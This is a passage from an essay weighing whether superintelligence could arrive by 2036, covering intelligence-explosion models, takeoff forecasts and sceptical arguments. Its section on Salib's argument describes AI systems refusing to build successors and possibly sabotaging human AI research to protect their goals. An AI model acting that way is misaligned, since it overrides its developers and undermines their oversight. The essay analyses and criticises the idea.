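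OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, its o1 model 142 in December 2024, and GPT-5 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on that model. Because the best score can only rise or stay level, no single release between GPT-4 and Astra can have raised it by more than about 17 points, which is roughly two years of progress at the old rate and a little over one year at the new rate. By AI Impacts' standard, even a moderate discontinuity would require a jump of at least 80 points.

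The leading model also changes often. On a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on 7 September 2026, with 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. This turnover fits Christiano's picture of a crowded field better than one in which a single project holds a decisive secret.

Measured progress has been continuous so far, though the change of pace in 2024 shows that a continuous trend can become much steeper. A smooth index is also little help in predicting which abilities come next. In the discussion Alexander reports, the writer Gwern Branwen makes this point about an older measure of how well a model predicts text. Scores on it improved steadily, but nobody could have told from them when a model would become useful. Yudkowsky adds that people would need to have watched AI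 develop on other planets to know which scores go with which dangerous abilities. Christiano answers that he is happy to make gradualist forecasts about jobs or revenue instead, and that critics who dislike those measures should propose others.

The data also come from years in which people still did most AI research. By Amdahl's law, research would go twice as fast if AI did half of the work instantly, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%, as long as nothing else held it back. So if the share of research that AI can do rises steadily, research could speed up only modestly for years and then sharply near the end.

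## The case for an intelligence explosion from software alone

The parts of AI research that still need people limit the speed of the whole, by Amdahl's law. Once AI can do all of it, that limit disappears. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that full automation could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps speeding up even without more chips.

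This is a middle position between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's. Progress could follow a smooth curve and still pack years of advances into a few months.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a confident version of the argument in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes a future in which such an explosion happens. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) is more cautious, and concludes from preliminary evidence that one is possible. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper is not independent support for their argument.

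### How better software leads to more research

"Software" here means everything that improves AI apart from hardware, such as training algorithms, data, code and the tools a trained model can use. A software improvement may let a model do the same work with less computing power, or do work that no earlier model could.

Suppose AI systems can do every job in an AI company's research department, and they discover how to run on half as much computing power. The company can now run twice as many of them on the same chips, and this larger workforce looks for the next improvement. If they instead find a more efficient way to train models, the company can train a more capable model on the same chips, giving it better researchers. Either way, the improvement helps the AI systems find the next one without a new factory or power station.

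AI could also design better chips, but that feedback loop is slower. As Chan and colleagues point out, manufacturing and construction usually take years, while a company can use better software in its own research almost immediately.

They also think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it takes place mostly on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the work these companies know best. Aschenbrenner adds that some of the field's biggest breakthroughs were very simple, such as the residual connection, which adds the input of part of a network to that part's output. Erdil and Barnett may be right that AI needs a wide range of skills to replace researchers fully, but those skills don't include laboratory chemistry or machine repair.

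Software already improves quickly with people doing most of the research. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, a compromise between two trends. The efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, while the cost of running a model of a given ability has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain part of the fall in running costs.

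### Millions of automated researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers one company could run today if it had the right model. They count in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

OpenAI has enough computing for inference to produce about ten trillion (10^13) tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 (5 × 10^5) tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the size of the workforce:

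10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands the leading AI companies employ now. The paper's range is 2 million to 200 million, because its estimate of the number of tokens per day of work could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction.

Aschenbrenner gets about 100 million researchers from a similar calculation, using the number of chips he expected for 2027. He assumes that people think at roughly 100 tokens a minute, or 48,000 in an eight-hour day. That is close to the lowest number Chan and colleagues consider, and a lower number means more researchers. He also expects that each automated researcher will soon work at 100 times human speed.

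Both estimates assume that an expert-level AI researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models, but it might cost far more. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first such systems have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought. Ten million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to solve this problem soon. But closing a thousandfold gap takes ten doublings of efficiency, which is five years at their estimate of the present pace. It would take less time if AI had already sped up the research.

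A company would also have to stop serving its customers to put all this computing into research. The argument doesn't depend on using all of it, though, because a tenth would support two million researchers on the central estimate.

To judge how much so many researchers would speed up research, Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse. If there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or they worked a tenth as fast, progress would probably slow dramatically. This is a good reason to think that research labour matters now, but a weaker reason to expect much from a thousandfold increase, because as a laboratory adds researchers, the main limit on its progress can shift from ideas to chips.

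### When the loop speeds up

A larger workforce makes progress faster at first. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary research programme that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version, and one and a half times as many in the other.

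| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Improvements become harder to find in both versions, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles. Eth and Davidson call the slowing case a "fizzle". In the accelerating case, the doublings shorten so quickly that any number of them would take less than eight months in total, a pattern no real process could continue indefinitely.

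Chan and colleagues express the same idea in an equation that economists often use for innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of the software and *t* is time, so the left side is the rate at which software improves. *E* is the effective amount of research labour, which depends on the number of researchers and on how fast and capable they are. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better.

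Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ

While people do the research, *E* grows only when companies hire more of them or give them better tools. Under full automation, better software itself supplies more research labour. The authors assume that *E* is then proportional to *A*, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the equation gives:

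growth rate = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, *r*, are the ratio λ/β. In a fully automated loop, the growth rate rises as the software improves if *r* is above 1, and falls if *r* is below 1.

Researchers can estimate *r* before any such loop exists. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and software quality doubles *r* = λ/β times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. An *r* of 2 means it doubles twice. Most central estimates for AI are above 1, though the uncertainty is wide.

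The weakest step is the assumption that research labour grows in proportion to software quality. This makes sense for efficiency gains, since if a model needs half as much computing power, twice as many copies can run on the same hardware. But when better training produces a more capable model, nobody knows how many ordinary researchers that model is worth. Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable". It could also underestimate the growth in research labour, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

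Progress could be quick for a while even if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that automation has already cut the software doubling time to one month. With an *r* of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly similar to today's rate of progress from hardware and software together. With an *r* of 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

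They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60%, assuming AI can fully automate AI research, the stock of chips stays fixed and people do not intervene to slow it down. They think it is more likely if full automation comes early, because more of the easy improvements will still be available.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of training.

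| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation | Software quality compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 times |

The growth rate increases tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which the paper rounds up to nine. After about 17 months, AI would advance as much in roughly five weeks as it does in a year at today's pace.

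Most of the dramatic progress would come after the first 17 months. By then, software quality would have risen about 500-fold, which is less than three years' growth in effective compute at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. But if the equation still held, all later doublings together would take less than two more months, and software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. According to the paper, such models break down in this way. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware speed is limited. Economists have also tested these models mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than an intelligence explosion.

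The result depends heavily on λ as well as *r*. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers overnight would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that added researchers may duplicate one another's work. In an earlier simulation of the same loop, Davidson set λ at 0.6. With that value and the same *r*, each doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before, and progress takes about 37 months, instead of 17, to become ten times as fast.

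In another respect the example is cautious, because it starts from today's pace, with no immediate boost from the millions of automated researchers that the same authors think a company could run. But it also leaves out shortages of chips and data, tasks that AI finds hard to automate, and training runs that take months. The authors discuss all of these obstacles and find the evidence on them mixed or indirect.

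Even the 37-month version fits within the decade if companies fully automate AI research by late 2033. The date of full automation may therefore matter as much to the claim about 2036 as the exact value of *r*.

### How far software could improve

Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the speed and eventual size of the explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. The number of chips stays fixed throughout.

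Davidson and Houlden used surveys and a simple economic model to estimate how much faster software would improve at the start. In the surveys, five AI researchers' answers implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, or 28 times when they considered each source of speed-up separately. In the economic model, 30 times as many researchers make progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they get in one another's way and share the same chips. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

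They also had to estimate how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They compare AI with human learning, which takes very roughly 10^24 computing operations from birth to skilled adulthood. They assume the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10^28 operations to train. That is 10,000 times as many, a gap of four orders of magnitude, though they allow for anything from two to six.

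Human learning is not the limit either. A person sees little data in one lifetime and spends much of that time on matters unrelated to work. Forethought lists several ways in which a machine could learn more efficiently:

| Source of improvement over human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More data than one lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
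| Better explanations and examples | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best traits found among humans | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate.

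These figures are mostly guesses. The list makes it plausible that the limit is far above human ability, but we can't tell from it whether software could improve a millionfold or a trillionfold. The largest past gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is about a hundredfold in three years.

They ran the simulation many times with different values for the starting speed, the returns to research and the distance to the limit. The results were:

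| Progress at the recent rate | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

"Progress" here includes the usual contribution from more computing, which they assume is half of the total. Software therefore has to advance by six years' worth to produce three years of overall progress. They do not expect 30 years of progress in one year without a major paradigm change.

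In the median case, most of the gain comes from the initial jump in research labour. If software improves eight times as fast, a year brings about four years of overall progress even without further acceleration. The median *r* starts at 1.2 and falls as software approaches its limit, dropping below 1 after only a sixth of the possible doublings. Progress then begins to slow. Several years of progress in one year are therefore possible with hardly any self-reinforcing acceleration, but ten years of progress in one year usually requires both high returns and a distant limit.

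One objection is that AI will take over research gradually rather than overnight. Davidson and Houlden therefore ran a version of their model in which AI's contribution grows over five years. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year stayed at about 60%, while the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30%. More optimistic assumptions in that version about returns and the distance to the limit probably explain the increase, so it doesn't show that gradual automation makes an explosion larger.

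Three years of AI progress at the recent pace is a large advance. About three years separated GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, from the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three separated that model from OpenAI's o3. Forethought expects that a similar advance, starting from the level of top human researchers, would produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many broad fields. Such AI would come close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but it might not outperform a whole research field, which *From AGI to ASI* requires of superintelligence.

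### From automated coder to superintelligence

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides the climb into stages, each with its own definition:

| Stage | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best people at programming for AI research, but with weaker judgement about what to research |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
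| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research vastly better than the best human researchers |
| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task vastly better than the best human |

For each step, the forecasters estimate how long people would need to make the software improvements without AI, and then how much AI would speed up the work. They put the speed-up at 5 times for the superhuman coder and 417 times for the superhuman AI researcher. Work that would take people ten years would take two years at the first speed and about nine days at the second.

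A small change in the assumed speed-up can therefore move the end of the takeoff by months or years. Forethought gives only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would be faster than in AI 2027's median scenario. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) separately estimates when the takeoff will start, with the arrival of the superhuman coder, assuming that no catastrophe, government or company slows development down.

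The AI Futures Project's revised model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier version did, largely because the team now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. The new model also separates programming from research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), superhuman research taste drives further acceleration in the takeoff phase. An AI that writes excellent code but chooses experiments poorly could waste scarce computing power.

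Aschenbrenner also expects the last parts of a researcher's job to be the hardest to automate, so he gives a slower alternative to reaching AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. In this version, AI speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027 and by more than 3 times a year later, when it can do over 90% of research. In 2028 or 2029, progress becomes more than ten times as fast and leads to superintelligence. He considers a tenfold speed-up modest because it would come from about a million times as much research effort.

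He also gives a rough argument that the loop would sustain itself. Algorithms were becoming about 100 times as efficient every four years, while the research effort at a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold over the same time. If a hundredfold improvement produces a hundredfold increase in automated labour, and the next hundredfold improvement needs only ten times as much labour as the last, progress accelerates. But the laboratory's stock of chips was also growing rapidly, and he attributes all of the improvement to the researchers.

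The last of AI 2027's stages requires more than better AI research. Chan and colleagues say AI could become superhuman at mathematics or breaking into computer systems long before it is superhuman overall. A model can practise mathematics and programming on problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, but in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Aschenbrenner expects automated AI researchers to remove the remaining weaknesses soon. They could fix those caused by poor algorithms, but if a model is weak because it lacks experimental data, somebody would still have to run the experiments.

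## The case against superintelligence from AI research within a decade

Sceptics doubt that AI research will produce superintelligence by the end of 2036 for different reasons. Some think today's methods cannot reach human level. Some expect human-level AI but only slow progress beyond it, and others accept rapid technical progress but think the world would take decades to adopt it. Any of these claims could be right while the others are wrong. Slow adoption, for example, would not stop a company from having a superintelligence in its data centre in 2035.

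### Language models and the need for a new method

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks AI companies are building the wrong kind of system. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

Children and animals learn most of what they know about the physical world by watching and acting, not from text. LeCun therefore proposed, in a 2022 paper, systems built around a world model, which predicts an action's results in rough outline so that the system can compare plans before acting. Language models instead predict fragments of text, and LeCun has argued that their mistakes accumulate. If each fragment has a probability *e* of making the answer permanently wrong, an answer of *n* fragments stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*.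 If *e* is 0.1%, the probability of a correct answer is 37% for a thousand fragments and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand.

Some of this now looks wrong. In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun said that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots were answering such questions correctly. The formula also assumes that a model can never recover from a slip, but current models often correct their own errors. If they couldn't, the long mathematical manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues describe would be almost impossible to produce.

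LeCun's broader doubt has held up better, since Genewein and colleagues list continual learning and robust planning among AI's remaining weaknesses. The recent successes in mathematics and programming are also little evidence of how well AI can do long, ill-defined work, such as deciding which research question a laboratory should fund for a year.

If LeCun is right, larger language models will not become superintelligent. AI research could still produce superintelligence by another method, and a change of paradigm is one of Genewein and colleagues' four routes. Finding that method would add an unknown number of years to the timeline, perhaps two and perhaps thirty. The best reply to LeCun is that language models could help find their replacement without reaching human level in everything, since they could run many more experiments on new designs than people can.

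### Friction in the loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that automated research will find new paradigms. He accepts that models already help build their successors. But in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that this will not cause a fast takeoff.

Lambert says a runaway loop must meet three conditions: models must be able to keep improving models, each improvement must lead to a larger one, and the process must not lose efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three and expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

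Part of the friction is that AI can automate only a narrow range of research. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, can already run training experiments to reduce a model's prediction errors. But a model with fewer errors is not always more useful, and the best researchers have to improve many things at once without making any of them worse. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the challenge of good post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. During his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, many people expected AutoML to automate the design of neural networks, but it never changed his job.

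Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher benefits greatly from three or four agents, and some people can make good use of thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. He also sees company politics as a smaller obstacle, because people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing.

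The similarity of the copies is a serious problem for Chan and colleagues' calculation, because duplicated work lowers λ, their measure of how much extra research labour helps. Their value of 1.40 for λ comes from research done mostly by people. If millions of near-identical AI researchers duplicated enough work to push λ below β, which is 1.01 in the same example, progress would slow down instead of speeding up.

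A commenter on Interconnects asks whether this friction is fixed or "just today's bottleneck". Companies could train models to pursue different ideas or to manage large teams, and in Lambert's example people go from one assistant to several within a few years. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses but does not measure how large they will be.

Linear progress could also be enough to reach superintelligence within a decade. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen steadily by about 15 points a year since 2024. Ten more years at that pace would add 150 points, more than three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Nobody knows what such a score would mean, but it would be hard to call it a small advance. Lambert himself thinks AI could soon be able to replace most remote workers, a common informal test for AGI.

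Lambert's essay is therefore better evidence against a fast takeoff than against superintelligence by 2036. He expects AI to make companies extremely good at refining existing methods, but not to supply the new ideas needed for abilities such as continual learning. The case against 2036 is stronger if LeCun is also right that language models cannot reach human level, because automated laboratories could then spend years perfecting a method that will never get there.

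### Growth that has to last

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a more general objection to intelligence explosions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that it would then improve at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, discusses a machine that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

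Many things grow explosively for a while and then stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that a few years of rapid growth are poor evidence for a long explosion, and that predicting one requires unusually strong evidence.

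Thorstad also gives reasons to expect AI progress to slow. Researchers find the easy ideas first, a single step that is hard to speed up can hold up all the others, and chips are running into limits of energy, money and physics. More computing power also tends to bring smaller than proportional gains in ability. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but hardly anyone would say that computers became more intelligent by the same factor.

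In Bostrom's steeper scenario, recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving a system's intelligence) falls as AI becomes more capable. Bostrom supports this scenario by supposing that capability has doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the research effort behind each doubling of transistor numbers grew about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

The extra effort does not refute Bostrom by itself. Transistor numbers grew far more than eighteenfold in that time, so each additional transistor required less research. Thorstad's argument also depends on his claim that ability grew only linearly. If eighteen times the effort produced the same yearly gain in ability, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold.

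But whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow about tenfold each decade.

In 2024, Thorstad wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of ability that consistently grew exponentially. A year later METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published one. It measured tasks by how long they take skilled people, and found that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This makes Thorstad's remark out of date, though most of the tasks involve software and the length of a task is not the same as intelligence.

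The best reply to the rest of Thorstad's argument is that models of a software explosion, such as Eth and Davidson's, already include diminishing returns. Thorstad acknowledges such models, and concedes that diminishing returns may matter little for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

That concession matters for the 2036 question because Forethought's median case requires about four years of ordinary progress in one year, not a thousandfold rise in intelligence. A system could also meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without being as far above us as we are above mice. Thorstad has a good case against the most extreme forecasts, but a much weaker one against forecasts of AI that clearly outperforms the best human experts.

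Later mathematical work supports him on the extreme cases. In Chan and colleagues' example, capability becomes infinite after about 19 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than such models suggest, because the time between generations would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. But growth can be faster than exponential even if that time stays the same. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. Capability then grows 120-fold in the first year and another 3,024-fold in the second, but never becomes infinite.

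### Whether an AI would build its successor

Most accounts of an intelligence explosion assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it would often have good reason not to. (He uses words such as "want" and "fear" for how an AI would behave, without claiming that it has feelings.)

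Salib takes his premises from people who think superintelligence could destroy humanity. They hold that a highly capable system can have any goal, that it has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever that goal is, and that alignment, making a system pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard. He argues that if these are reasons for people not to build something more capable than themselves, they are equally reasons for an AI not to.

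An AI cannot reliably avoid the problem by training its successor with the same rewards it received itself, because training does not reliably produce the goal that it rewards. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training, there were always fewer keys than chests. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys, including the useless ones.

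An AI trained to make paper clips might end up with the goal of bending metal. A more capable successor might find that casting paper clips is more efficient, and then compete with the first AI for metal. The first AI couldn't simply copy its real goal into the successor, because the goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

What the AI does then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities:

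| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, recognising the risk, alignment | Improves itself for a while, then pauses to solve alignment | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, alignment, recognising the risk | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| Recognising the risk first, then the others in either order | Waits until it can improve itself safely | Low |
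| Alignment first, then the others in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to be able to recognise the risk of creating more powerful AI first, then to improve themselves, and only then to solve alignment. Most people can understand why a powerful AI might be dangerous, but only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". AI systems might also sabotage human research to stop people from creating something more capable.

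Salib observed in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain the risk but did not seem very good at AI research. The point about research is out of date, since agents now run small training experiments by themselves. Models also contribute to their successors, and Epoch AI's index shows no plateau. None of this yet refutes Salib's prediction, which concerns systems that could improve themselves without human direction.

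The main weakness of the argument is that the AI may not get to decide, because a company can retrain or replace a model that refuses to work on its successor. Salib concedes that people could push AI beyond human level themselves, including by running millions of human-level systems together, much like the workforce Chan and colleagues describe. An AI would also have no reason to refuse if its main goal were to do what its developers ask. Some improvements, such as a way to run the same model on half as many chips, should not threaten its goals much.

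Salib's argument is most useful against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which a system starts improving itself on its own initiative. It gives little reason to expect superintelligence to arrive later if companies are directing the research.

### From capability to power in the world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus on what happens when people use AI rather than on what it can do. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and restated it a few months later in a newsletter of the same name. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

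They divide the path from research to social change into four stages: invention, product development, early adoption and adaptation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives programming as an example. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and adaptation might eventually bring software tailored to each person.

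Each stage has its own speed limit. People need time to learn new tools, and organisations and laws often change even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the consequences of not modernising it are well known. In 2025, nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply soon afterwards because GPT-5 began choosing such a model automatically. A product change can evidently remove some barriers within weeks, but not those created by hospital procedures or national laws.

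Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the idea of superintelligence. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people gain by using tools, including AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI, and they regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

This comparison works only while people add something to the team. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers play chess far better than people, but think few real-world tasks are like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

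The prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The prediction could still be correct as worded, because it concerns persuading people to act against their interests, and giving to charity doesn't necessarily do that. The forecasting prediction may hold because elections depend partly on chance, so even a perfect forecaster could beat a good team only slightly. That reason has little to do with AI research, where there is no similarly obvious limit on how much training methods can improve.

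Several critics reject Narayanan and Kapoor's larger argument. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that adoption will be slow and that AI progress faces strict speed limits. *AI is not normal technology* argues more simply that a technology whose effects are gradual at first can still turn out to be unlike earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that AI capabilities will stop improving, so a laboratory breakthrough would not prove them wrong.

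The most important reply for the 2036 question is that an AI company can use its own models without waiting for hospitals, regulators or customers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that leading laboratories will automate much of their research and engineering, and that within a year or two each one's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Even if this automation happens more slowly, low use of AI among doctors or office workers will not hold it back.

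Slow adoption would still matter a great deal for jobs, wages and public safety, and could reduce the revenue that pays for more chips. But it would not by itself rule out superintelligence by 2036. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that outside bottlenecks limit the building of powerful AI as well as its use, and that an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

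## Human enhancement and brain emulation as other routes

If AI research stalls, as some sceptics expect, superintelligence could still come from people with better brains or from computer copies of brains. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses four routes besides AI: whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks of people.

Some supporters of human enhancement and brain emulation predict that one of these routes will produce superintelligence before AI research does. Others think AI research will need something these routes can provide, such as smarter scientists or a better understanding of the brain. A third group wants society to choose human enhancement over AI because enhancement is slower and easier to govern. Yudkowsky holds this last view and still expects AI to come first if nobody intervenes.

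### Amplified people and connected people

In *The coming technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence by 2023. He thought it might come from AI, from improvements to human biology, or from links between people and computers so close that the users would count as superhuman.

Vinge believed nobody could prevent superhuman intelligence from emerging, but that people could influence how it began. He therefore recommended more work on what he called intelligence amplification. He expected extending human intelligence to be easier than creating a machine equivalent from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a mind. He counted ordinary computers as an early form of amplification, since an educated person with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence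 test.

Language models have since got around much of the difficulty Vinge described, because they learn from what people have written.

Bostrom rates the four routes very differently, according to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* and the reading group's summaries of his book:

| Route | How it would raise intelligence | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | A software copy of a brain could run fast and in many copies | Can lead to full superintelligence |
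| Biological enhancement | Nutrition, drugs and above all genetic selection | May produce a weak form of superintelligence, and would speed up work on AI and emulation |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Implants could add memory or fast calculation | Unlikely to produce superintelligence |
| Networks and organisations | People could communicate better, have better incentives and pool what they know | Already improving gradually, and a large enough system might become superintelligent |

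Networks are the hardest of these to assess because humanity already is one. Writing, printing, money and the internet have let groups solve problems that no member could solve alone. *SRG 4*, the summary that covers this route, mentions the internet as a candidate for a superintelligent network. But Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with such a network, so by their definition a superintelligence must outperform a good human organisation. In the discussion below the summary, one participant expects teams of people with ever better AI to have no upper limit. Another replies that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

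### Choosing embryos

Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people with their test scores or years of schooling. A polygenic score is the sum of the estimated effects of all the variants a person carries, and it roughly predicts that person's intelligence.

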